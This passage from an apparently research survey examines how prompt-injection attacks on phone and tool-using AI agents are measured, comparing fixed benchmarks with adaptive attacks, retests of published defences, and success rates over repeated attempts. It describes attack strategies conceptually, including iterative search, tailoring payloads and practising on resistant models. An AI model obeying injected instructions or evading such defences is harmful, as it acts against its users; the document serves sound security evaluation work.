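Here $D$ is the set of attacked cases, $x'$ is the clean partner of case $x$, $g(x)$ is the option the attacker wants, $\hat{c}_r$ is the agent's choice in run $r$, and $R$ is the number of runs, normally ten.

The agent AppAgent, running on Qwen2.5-VL, made a choice in 42.0% of clean cases and 72.4% of cases attacked with the most elaborate text payload. Its share of acceptable choices also rose, from 28.4% to 46.9%. The agent seemed to improve by both measures, but the attacker had steered it in 45.8% of cases. Both measures can rise under attack because the attacker's option is sometimes acceptable, and because a payload can push an agent to choose when it might otherwise make no choice. Under attack, the agents spent a smaller share of their actions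 on searching, filtering and scrolling.

Pairing doesn't remove chance entirely. Some tasks have several acceptable answers. If an agent picked at random among five acceptable hotels, independently in each run, it would meet the formula's conditions 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8) even if the payload did nothing. Using the same random seed for both runs may reduce this effect, but the lowest success rates in DIBench could still partly reflect chance.

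This sort of comparison is the best argument for fixed attacks. Because every agent faces the same payload on the same screen, a difference in their scores can't be due to one of them facing a cleverer attacker. Another laboratory can repeat the test, and running it on a new model takes little work once the cases exist. Fixed screens also avoid exposing other people to the attacks. Hu and colleagues altered screenshots of the commercial apps and did live runs only in their simulated ones, rather than publish hostile listings on real shopping and travel sites, where customers or their agents might have come across them.

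A fixed list also has the drawback that a detector's average score can depend heavily on how many attacks of each kind the designers included. In DIBench, one detector that used only the screenshot caught 99.7% of the most elaborate text payloads but only 18.2% of the plainest, with no false alarms on clean screens.

### Trouble without an attacker

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the environment much less predictable in *AnTrap*, a set of 236 live tasks presented in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* Software interferes at varying points in a run by opening an unexpected window, hiding part of the screen, freezing the app or moving the agent's tap away from its target. The user's task always remains possible, and the score depends only on whether the agent completes it.

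All 16 models did worse with these faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 74.2% to an average of 66.5%, Gemini 3 Pro from 72.9% to 63.6% and GPT-5.4 from 65.3% to 56.6%. Human scores on the same tasks fell only from 94.1% to 93.4%, though some of the faults don't apply to humans. The scoring is also lenient, because agents get three attempts at each task.

Gan and colleagues then trained two small models by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completed tasks. They trained each model once on clean tasks, and then separately on each kind of fault. These are the results for GUI-Owl-7B:

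| Condition in the test | Before training | Trained on clean tasks | Trained on the same fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected window or alert | 43.2% | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| Part of the screen hidden | 57.6% | 58.9% | 66.5% |
| Tap moved off target | 59.3% | 62.7% | 67.4% |
| False or outdated screen | 40.7% | 41.9% | 45.8% |
| App frozen | 42.4% | 42.8% | 44.9% |
| Sudden jump out of the app | 26.3% | 27.5% | 29.2% |
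| Repeated loop | 35.6% | 36.0% | 36.4% |

Practice helped with faults that last a single step but did little for those that last several, where the agent has to notice from its own history that it is getting nowhere. Gan and colleagues conclude that training in such environments can't resolve these longer faults. That is a strong claim to base on two models of about seven billion parameters and one training method, and they didn't try training on recorded examples of recovery.

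The gains on short faults also need careful interpretation. In the last column, the model was trained and tested on the same kind of fault, so the results don't show whether practice with one fault helps with another. AnTrap also has no attacker trying to obtain money or data, and some of its faults alter the agent's own output, which an outsider who can only publish content couldn't do. It measures an agent's ability to recover from faults, which the agent also needs under attack, but a low score doesn't mean that an attacker would succeed.

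### Dynamic does not mean adaptive

GhostEI-Bench and AnTrap correctly describe their tests as dynamic, because the environment changes while the agent works. But neither test is adaptive, because nothing the agent does in one run changes what it meets in the next. For example, opening a banking app might trigger a pop-up. If the agent closes the pop-up, the same one will still appear in the next run when the agent opens the app.

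| Benchmark | Environment | Payload | What responds to the agent | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench | Live | Fixed | The apps | No separate figure |
| AgentHazard | Live and recorded | Fixed | In live runs, the apps; the payload appears with its target screen | Certain on recorded screens; no separate figure for live runs |
| GhostEI-Bench | Live | Fixed | The apps; a preset action triggers the pop-up | No; benign failures are a rough substitute |
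| MobileWorldSafety | Live | Fixed | The apps | Recorded |
| DIBench | Recorded and live | Fixed | The simulated apps | Certain on recorded screens |
| AnTrap | Live | Preset kinds of fault; some text generated during the run | The apps | Software puts the fault directly into the run |

Of these benchmarks, AnTrap comes closest to testing adaptive attacks, because a language model can write the text of a pop-up while the agent is working. The wording may then differ between runs, but the software doesn't keep the versions that worked and discard the others.

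DIBench's results suggest roughly how much even a little feedback would help an attacker. Against AppAgent running on Qwen3-VL, its five text payloads succeeded between 7.4% and 43.7% of the time, with an average of 26.5%. An attacker who tried all five on his own phone and kept the best would therefore succeed about two thirds more often than with the average payload, without writing anything new. He would also need to know which agent he was facing, because the payload that worked best on AppAgent came second on Mobile-Agent-E, which ran on the same model. A different payload did best there, at 50.3%.

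## Published defences retested by attackers who adapted

Researchers who retest published defences study how each defence works, write an attack for it, and revise the attack until it succeeds or they run out of ideas. They use much more of what an attacker could learn than someone who tries five ready-made payloads and keeps the best one. The practice developed in work on image classifiers, where researchers overturned most of the results they retested.

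### Image classifiers in 2018 and 2020

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. Attackers usually find the alteration using the gradient, which is calculated from the model's internals and shows which small changes would push the classifier furthest towards an error. By 2018, developers of defences routinely tested them against such attacks, and many reported good results.

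Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. Seven depended on making the gradient useless, such as by adding randomness or a step that has no gradient. This stopped the usual attacks from finding the classifier's errors but did little to remove them. By averaging over the randomness or substituting an approximate gradient, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. One of the six resized and padded each image at random. It had kept 32.8% accuracy under its developers' strongest attack, and they had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found a way to run one, which reduced accuracy to zero.

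The other two defences performed as their developers had claimed. Both used adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks generated for the purpose. In the stronger of the two, the developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. That model classified only 47% of a standard set of small photographs correctly under attack, compared with about 95% for an ordinary classifier on unaltered pictures.

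Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one, even though almost all had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. Twelve of the 13 teams behind the defences confirmed the results.

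The developers' tests had mostly failed for simple reasons. Some teams reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others gave the attack several goals at once, so that progress on one hindered progress on another. One detector had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, but it caught none of the altered images that Tramèr and colleagues made to look ordinary on the properties it measured.

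One defence, which Tramèr and colleagues had expected to resist their attacks, kept some of its strength. Its accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. But even 37% was lower than adversarial training alone would give.

### Twelve defences for language models

Much of this practice lapsed when researchers turned to language models. Developers of defences went back to testing against fixed lists of known attacks, or ran general-purpose search programs on small budgets. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 of these defences. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and included researchers from both of the earlier retests. Two of the defences guard against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of a model, and the other ten guard against prompt injection.

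The defences work in four ways. Some change the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to remind the model of it. Others train the model on examples of attacks. A third group places a separate detector before or after the model. The last group relies on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON, which belongs to this group, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the agent has read. In the hotel errand, if the agent still tried to forward the itinerary on this second run, it would be following the email's instructions, and MELON would raise an alarm.

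All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes payloads, scores each one by running it against the defended system, selects those that came closest to working, and uses them to write the next round. The attacker can be an algorithm with access to the model's internals, a language model that learns from its scores, a language model that reworks earlier attempts, or a person. The scores have to reflect partial progress, because an attacker who learns only that each attempt failed is guessing at random.

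The attacks succeeded 98% and 100% of the time against the two jailbreak defences. Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the injection defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, calendars and travel bookings by calling software functions rather than tapping a screen. Their search program could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares its results with AgentDojo's fixed attack for seven of these defences. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the last is for GPT-5 Mini.

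| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
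| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search program reached 96%.

The top row shows that the adaptive attack is much stronger than the fixed one even against a model with no defence, so some of the jump between the two columns has nothing to do with the defences. A fairer measure of a defence is how much it reduces an attack's success rate compared with no defence. By that measure, MELON removed all of the fixed attack's successes against Gemini but only 11% of the adaptive attack's. PIGuard removed all of the fixed attack's successes and 29% of the adaptive attack's, but the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it.

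For Gemini, the fixed test ranked the defences in roughly the same order as the adaptive attack did. The same two defences did best on both, and only Model Armor was far out of place. For GPT-5 Mini, the fixed test could not rank the defences because its attack never succeeded, even with no defence. All eight set-ups therefore got perfect scores, but the search program later broke each of them in between 47% and 81% of scenarios.

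Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. Most of their results support this, but with Spotlighting, GPT-5 Mini's attack success rate fell from 75% to 47% without loss of ordinary performance. With 80 scenarios, sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a gap that wide. However, the search program made only one run per scenario, its results vary a lot between runs, and the other three models showed no comparable benefit. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the GPT-5 Mini rates as well.

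### What people added

The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote payloads by hand, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place.

The search program and the competitors both tried the same 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 20, and at least one person succeeded in each of the 29. The comparison favours the people because it sets one run of a program against a crowd, and the program did better than two of the three individuals who attempted all 29. But if Nasr and colleagues had used only the program, they would have recorded as secure nine scenarios that people broke.

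The competition also shows roughly how much harder a defence can make an attack. In the scenario used to test MELON, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without the defence, and 0.4% with it. That difference would matter to an attacker who can try only a few times, although the main results count the defence as broken. These percentages are rough, however, because the competitors' skill and effort must have varied a good deal between challenges. In the PromptGuard scenario, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% without the detector to 23.8% with it, and the detector can hardly have helped the attackers.

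### Stronger attacks and better-fitted ones

The AgentDojo results compare a fixed template with a long search, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from fitting the attack to the defence. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, isolates that effect more cleanly. It retested eight defences of tool-using agents on 100 cases. Half of the attacks were meant to cause direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and half to steal data. The agents ran on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B.

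Fixed attacks succeeded in 56% of cases against the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% against the undefended Llama agent. Most of the defences lowered the Vicuna figure, in one case to 12%. Zhan and colleagues then used a program to optimise text against each defence, and added that text to each payload. Every defence they tested on either agent now failed more than half the time. One detector had flagged 61% of the original attacks on the Vicuna agent but flagged only 1% of the adapted ones.

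Two of the defences were also tested with text that the same kind of program had optimised against the undefended agent. One of these defences filters out content that reads like gibberish, and the other rewords content before the agent sees it.

| Defence | Agent | Optimised without regard to the defence | Optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
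| Gibberish filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both columns report optimised attacks, so the difference between them is largely what the attacker gains from knowing the defence. In three of the four rows, that knowledge more than doubles the success rate. The gain is smaller for the rewording defence on the Vicuna agent, where the unadapted attack already succeeded more than half the time.

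The experiment is weaker evidence about products on sale. The models are small and old, and the attacker had full access to the agent, the defence and their prompts. Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone, never in combination, and didn't measure how much the defences interfere with ordinary use. Their attacks also steered only the agent's next step. On the Llama agent, they succeeded on average in 87% of the direct-harm cases but only 57% of the data thefts, which take two steps. An attack on a phone agent may need many more steps.

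### Breaking a defence and certifying one

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. Failed attacks therefore cannot establish that a defence is secure, however many there are, because a single successful attack would refute the claim.

An attack refutes a defence only if it really succeeds and stays within what the defence is claimed to stop. Automated scoring can count failed attacks as successes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model earned high scores by exploiting a quirk of the scoring without getting past the defence, so they checked all their attacks by hand. To meet the second condition, Athalye and colleagues kept their access and their changes to the images within the limits set in each defence's paper. A broken defence may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues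 accept that detectors block some unsophisticated attacks and can be useful as one part of a larger system.

How much reassurance survival offers depends on the test's record of finding weaknesses that exist. Let $b$ be the probability, before the test, that somebody could break the defence, and $d$ the probability that the test finds the break if there is one. If the test never reports a false break, then

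$$P(\text{breakable} \mid \text{survived}) = \frac{b(1-d)}{b(1-d) + (1-b)}$$

The search program found 20 of the 29 breaks that people found, so $d$ is about 0.69. If someone is 90% sure that a defence is breakable, a failed search lowers that only to 74%, while a starting point of 50% falls to 24%. Given the retests of 2018, 2020 and 2025, the higher starting point seems more reasonable for a new defence of a familiar kind.

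The value of $d$ can also drop to zero unnoticed. Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A developer who tunes a defence until the search program fails may have built one of these, so they treat survival against earlier attacks as only a sanity check. They also argue that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence. Language models have since weakened that argument somewhat, because an attacking model can read about the defence. In one set of experiments, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the methods section of each defence's paper. But the nine scenarios that only people broke suggest that automation hasn't yet replaced human attackers.

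*RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, describes an attempt to attack the resulting models with *PISmith* (2026), which trains a language model to write injections. In most set-ups the attacking model never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper doesn't report these runs as evidence of robustness, and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

A mathematical proof could in principle show that a defence will hold against attackers who adapt. Some image classifiers come with a proof that no change to an image within a stated limit will alter their answer. But the proof covers only changes within that limit, and the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes attacks that defeated certified defences too. For a phone agent, it would be difficult even to state the limit, because the attacker doesn't have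 to stay close to an original message and may write whatever a stranger can publish.

### The objection that such attackers are unrealistic

A developer might reply that nobody outside a laboratory has this much access or computing power. *RAISED* makes a mild version of this point. It describes adaptive attacks as an extra capability for the attacker and a separate question from the one it tests.

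Nasr and colleagues respond that they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample resources, since otherwise a test may measure the attacker's limits rather than the defence's strength. The exception is a defence that would take more computation to break than anyone has, as good encryption does. A defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in 24 hours doesn't qualify. Athalye and colleagues took much the same view in 2018, and added that a realistic attacker should at least know the model's design and be able to query it.

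The results support the reply on computing power. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 46 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defence, and between 38 and 110 against GPT-5 Mini. These medians exclude failed searches, so they leave out the hardest scenarios. Still, someone with their own copy of a product could make that many attempts by hand.

The point about access is stronger. Zhan and colleagues' attacker needed the model's internals, which makers of commercial phone agents normally keep private. Nasr and colleagues' search program didn't need them, but when it attacked detectors it received their confidence scores, which a commercial product might not reveal. Knowledge of the defence seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for MELON. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without being told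 about the defence and in 95% with full knowledge of it.

Neither reply addresses tailoring. In every AgentDojo scenario, the attacker knew what the user had asked for and could write a payload for that one request. The resulting rates are lower bounds on $V$, not on $W$, the ceiling for an attacker who uses the same payload for every errand. The objection is a good reason not to read these figures as forecasts of real losses. But the original claims still fail, because most of the developers had reported near-zero rates from tests that also used known tasks, with a fixed payload, and changing the payload was enough to raise those rates.

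### Retests in 2026

Later retests find smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. Averaged over the defences, the attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on the small model Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. The defences that did best against fixed attacks, again including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, failed up to 50% of the time under adaptive attack. That is well below the rates Nasr and colleagues reached, but the models and attacks differ, so a weaker attacker could explain the whole difference.

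Newer models may also be harder to break. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reuses the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A ready-made attack program broke two of them, and the researchers' own adaptive one broke six with a budget of 25 queries. In 2025, the search program had broken at least half of the 80 within 13 queries when it attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence. The results can't be compared directly because the attackers differ, and the 2026 researchers still conclude that prompt injection is unsolved. They found that a defending model's resistance fell as they used stronger models to attack it, so a model that scores well against this year's attacker may do worse against later ones.

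Any improvement may come partly from a return to the method that survived in 2018. *PISmith* describes GPT-Red, an OpenAI system that trains an attacking model and several defending models against each other, so that the attacker must keep finding new weaknesses as the defenders improve. OpenAI used it in training GPT-5.6 and reports several times fewer failures than the previous model on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. OpenAI ran that test itself, and a stranger's email to a phone agent poses a different threat from direct injection.

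The defences that have held up best don't rely on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations. Every configuration that left the model to protect itself eventually failed. Program code that checked each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. For independent attempts by an attacker of fixed skill, that result would put the true leak rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But an adaptive attacker's attempts aren't independent, and a better attacker might try something that none of the 15,000 did. The task also suits program code unusually well because the developer knows in advance which secrets must not appear, whereas nobody can list every message that a phone agent shouldn't send.

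Progent is a defence that uses program code to check an agent's actions against written rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which hasn't been peer reviewed, reports a retest in which the attack success rate fell from 4.2% before adaptation to 2.6% after it. This result calls for caution, because a thorough search should do at least as well as the fixed payloads. Either the adaptive attack was weak or the difference is noise, which is quite possible with a sample size reported as $n = 3$. The paper leaves stronger attacks and stronger models to future work. It also cites a separate study which found that Progent was hard to set up with the right rules for realistic tasks and blocked legitimate actions too often.

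Nasr and colleagues did not retest one family of defences because their attack was bound to fail against it in most of the chosen scenarios. In these systems the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside content, so nothing in an email can add a step. This guarantees protection against the forwarded itinerary, but not against a false address in the booking. It also restricts the agent to tasks it can plan in advance, and a phone agent usually has to see a screen before it knows where to tap next.

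## Agent tests that count repeated attempts

A language model doesn't always respond to the same screen in the same way. An agent that ignores a hostile email once may obey it the next time, so an attacker can gain by resending it, and can gain more by rewriting it after each failure. A benchmark that runs each prewritten attack once measures neither effect. In January 2025, a US government institute published measurements of both in an agent that had resisted older attacks well.

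### A government retest on AgentDojo

The institute worked with AgentDojo, a benchmark that Nasr and colleagues later used to retest published defences. Researchers at ETH Zurich built it around four simulated settings: a bank, a travel booking service, a team chat, and an office with email, calendar and cloud files. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case pairs a user's task with a harmful goal and puts the attacker's text where a stranger's words would normally appear, such as the body of an email.

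After each run, code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent carried out the harmful goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also describes a useful control, in which the agent receives the attacker's goal as if the user had requested it. This shows whether the agent can perform the action.

The AgentDojo paper describes its own attacks as relatively simple and suggests adding stronger ones. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, did so in the work behind *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It tested an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded against the agent 11% of the time.

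Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office errands and tested them on errands they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The new attacks had to work on errands their writers hadn't used in developing them, whereas attackers in the retests of published defences could tailor their payloads to each request. The new attacks also did well in the bank, the travel service and the chat. An attacker who can't tailor his payload, and whose ceiling is therefore $W$ rather than $V$, may still succeed most of the time. The model is old, so the 81% has little bearing on current products. But neither institute had a product to defend, while most results from newer models come from organisations that do.

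### Five harms in one average

CAISI also added harms that AgentDojo hadn't covered: running a program from an unknown web address, sending out large amounts of the user's data, and emailing a suspicious link to everyone the user was due to meet. It could often get the agent to do all three.

It then looked closely at five goals. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The others were to run a malicious script, to pass on a login code, to send each of the day's meeting partners a personalised phishing email, and to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time.

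The rates for individual goals varied widely around that average. The malicious script often succeeded, and it is one of the worst outcomes because it can enable further attacks on the user's computer. Stealing a large amount of data succeeded much less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it because the damage would be much greater. An average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom demand. A developer could therefore improve the score noticeably by stopping only the harmless email, without preventing any serious harm.

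CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. That is a large increase, but it would have been much larger if every case were equally easy to attack.

### From one try to many

Let $p$ be the probability that a single try succeeds. If the tries are independent, the probability that all $k$ of them fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the probability of at least one success is

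$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 2\%$ and $k = 50$, this is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. An attack that fails 49 times out of 50 is therefore more likely than not to succeed at least once against someone who receives it 50 times.

But a published rate of 2% is usually an average over many scenarios, and the formula requires the probability for each one. Suppose attacks never work in half the scenarios and work 4% of the time in the other half. The average is still 2%, but within 50 tries the attacker succeeds in about 87% of the vulnerable scenarios, or about 43.5% of all scenarios. In the most uneven case, the attack always works in one scenario in 50 and never works in the rest, so the rate stays at 2% however many times the attacker tries.

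A single-try average of 2% is thus compatible with anything from 2% to 64% within 50 tries. In general, if scenario $j$ has probability $p_j$ and the average over $m$ scenarios is $\bar{p}$, then

$$\bar{p} \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_j)^k\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar{p})^k$$

The right-hand side is the result when all the scenarios are equally vulnerable. If some are more vulnerable than others, the result is lower, because extra attempts add little in a scenario where attacks already succeed easily.

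CAISI's results show how much an attack's chance of success can vary between scenarios. In about a fifth of the cases, the attack failed all 25 times. If it had a 57% chance of success per try in every case, the probability of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion. Its chance must have been very low in most of the cases where it always failed, since with a 10% chance per try it would have succeeded at least once 93% of the time.

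The upper limit assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. If he rewrites his payload after each failure, $p$ can rise and the result can exceed the limit. If the model responds almost identically every time, he gains little by resending the same email and would do better to send a different one. A real attacker also risks being noticed, since fifty strange emails in a week might alert the user or the mail provider.

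The average success rate on a single try is the right figure for an attacker who doesn't care which victim he catches, such as a seller who plants a hostile product description and waits for customers. If 5,000 phone agents read the description once each and the average success rate over their errands is 2%, he can expect about 100 successes, however unevenly the risk is spread. The average is not enough when he wants one particular person's money and can keep trying.

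### A quarter of a million attempts by the public

Public competitions supply far more attempts than a laboratory's own staff could make. The security company Gray Swan hosted one in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Some agents used software tools, some wrote code and others operated a computer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

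The models faced an average of about 19,000 attempts each, so even a model that failed only once in 5,000 independent attempts would almost certainly have failed at least once by the end. None of the 13 was immune, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable ones weren't consistently more resistant.

Gray Swan, CAISI, the UK institute and several AI developers analysed the data together. The results got more outside scrutiny than a developer's own test does, although some partners had an interest in how the models performed.

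After the competition, the researchers tried the successful attacks on other models and in other scenarios, and some worked across many of them. Attacks that had beaten a resistant model were especially likely to work on a less resistant one, but not the other way round. An attacker who doesn't know which agent his victim uses therefore has a better chance if he practises on the most resistant model he can get. For the same reason, a collection of attacks that beat less resistant models will make a more resistant model look safer than it is.

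Attackers' experience also affects their success rate. In an earlier competition with 22 models, held in March and April 2025, OpenAI's o3 joined late. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3. The likely reason is that competitors had already had weeks to practise on the other models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks selected from the more recent competition. The attacks cover 41 kinds of harmful behaviour, with at most nine for each pairing of a model and a behaviour. Most of the attack texts remain private, but anyone can request an evaluation on the full set. The participating developers received the attacks on their own models, so their later models may score better partly because of training on those attacks.

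### Fifteen tries at the newest models

OpenAI and Anthropic now both publish results from benchmarks of this kind. The test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions earlier that year. The estimated probability of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over the harmful behaviours, was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, an outside company, carried out the evaluation with OpenAI, but OpenAI published the result.

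These figures count repeated attempts, but the benchmark only replays fixed attacks that competitors had adapted to the models they faced at the time. Attacks on weaker models seldom transfer to stronger ones, so people who spent the same effort attacking Astra itself would probably do better than 8.5%.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are lower. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The most resistant model from another company was Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. OpenAI's figure for Sol was 27.0%, so the two companies can't have run quite the same test. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra therefore don't show how much safer one is than the other.

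Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, tested without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products, had similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But in tests of coding and computer use, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, and Anthropic warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as outside testers, but doesn't credit them with the injection results.

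Tests of older Claude models cover longer series of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from another Gray Swan benchmark, which allowed up to 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 across 200 attempts. The last column below applies the formula to each single-attempt rate, as if every scenario were equally vulnerable.

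| Model and test | One try | Repeated tries | Formula with equal scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five harms | 57% | 80% within 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
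| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

In every row the measured rate is below the formula's figure, as expected if some scenarios are harder than others. For Opus 4.5 the formula is fairly close at ten attempts but badly wrong at 100, so a short series isn't enough to predict the result of a long one. The last column is rough for Opus 5 because a single-try rate rounded to 0.2% could be anywhere between 0.15% and 0.25%. The measured figures are still concerning, since a first-try rate of 4.7% rose to 63% after 100 attempts.

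### Attackers that developers keep in-house

Developers also build attackers that respond to the model under test, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier public competition, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that people broke scenarios their search program couldn't. OpenAI ran the GPT-Red comparison itself. It trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest training jobs of this type, so ordinary criminals probably don't have anything equivalent yet.

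GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine, built by Andon Labs, in OpenAI's office. It first practised in a simulation, then achieved all three of its goals against the live machine, including cancelling another customer's order.

On OpenAI's own indirect injection test, 0.21% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against Astra, down from 3.77% for the previous model, which is about an eighteenfold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement was only about threefold. The two tests count attempts differently, which may explain part of the gap, but converting the 15-attempt figures to single attempts with the formula still gives only about a 3.5-fold improvement. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so they have been trained most on its style of attack.

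Comparison with the previous generation shows a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol made gains on OpenAI's direct injection test, but it was barely better than GPT-5.5 in the benchmark results that Schneier quotes (20.0% against 20.8%), though those attacks were indirect. The ranking of models can also change between tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the smaller variants Terra and Luna have slightly lower failure rates than Sol on OpenAI's indirect tests, at 3.32% and 2.94%. On the benchmark Anthropic used, Sol was the most resistant of the GPT-5.6 models.

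OpenAI's 0.21% is an average over individual queries, so it doesn't show how many scenarios an attacker can break with repeated attempts. Suppose an attacker makes 100 queries in each scenario, succeeding once in half of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average failure rate per query is 0.5%, although the attacker has broken half the scenarios. For jailbreaks, OpenAI uses a stricter measure, under which a model passes only if it stays safe in all $n$ attempts. The same measure for indirect injections would be much more informative about a phone agent than the average per query. Outsiders can't calculate it because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

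Google takes a similar approach with Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a set of adaptive attacks that Google runs continuously against successive versions of the model. Google therefore doesn't judge a new version only by the attacks that beat the old one, but here too the developer is testing its own product.

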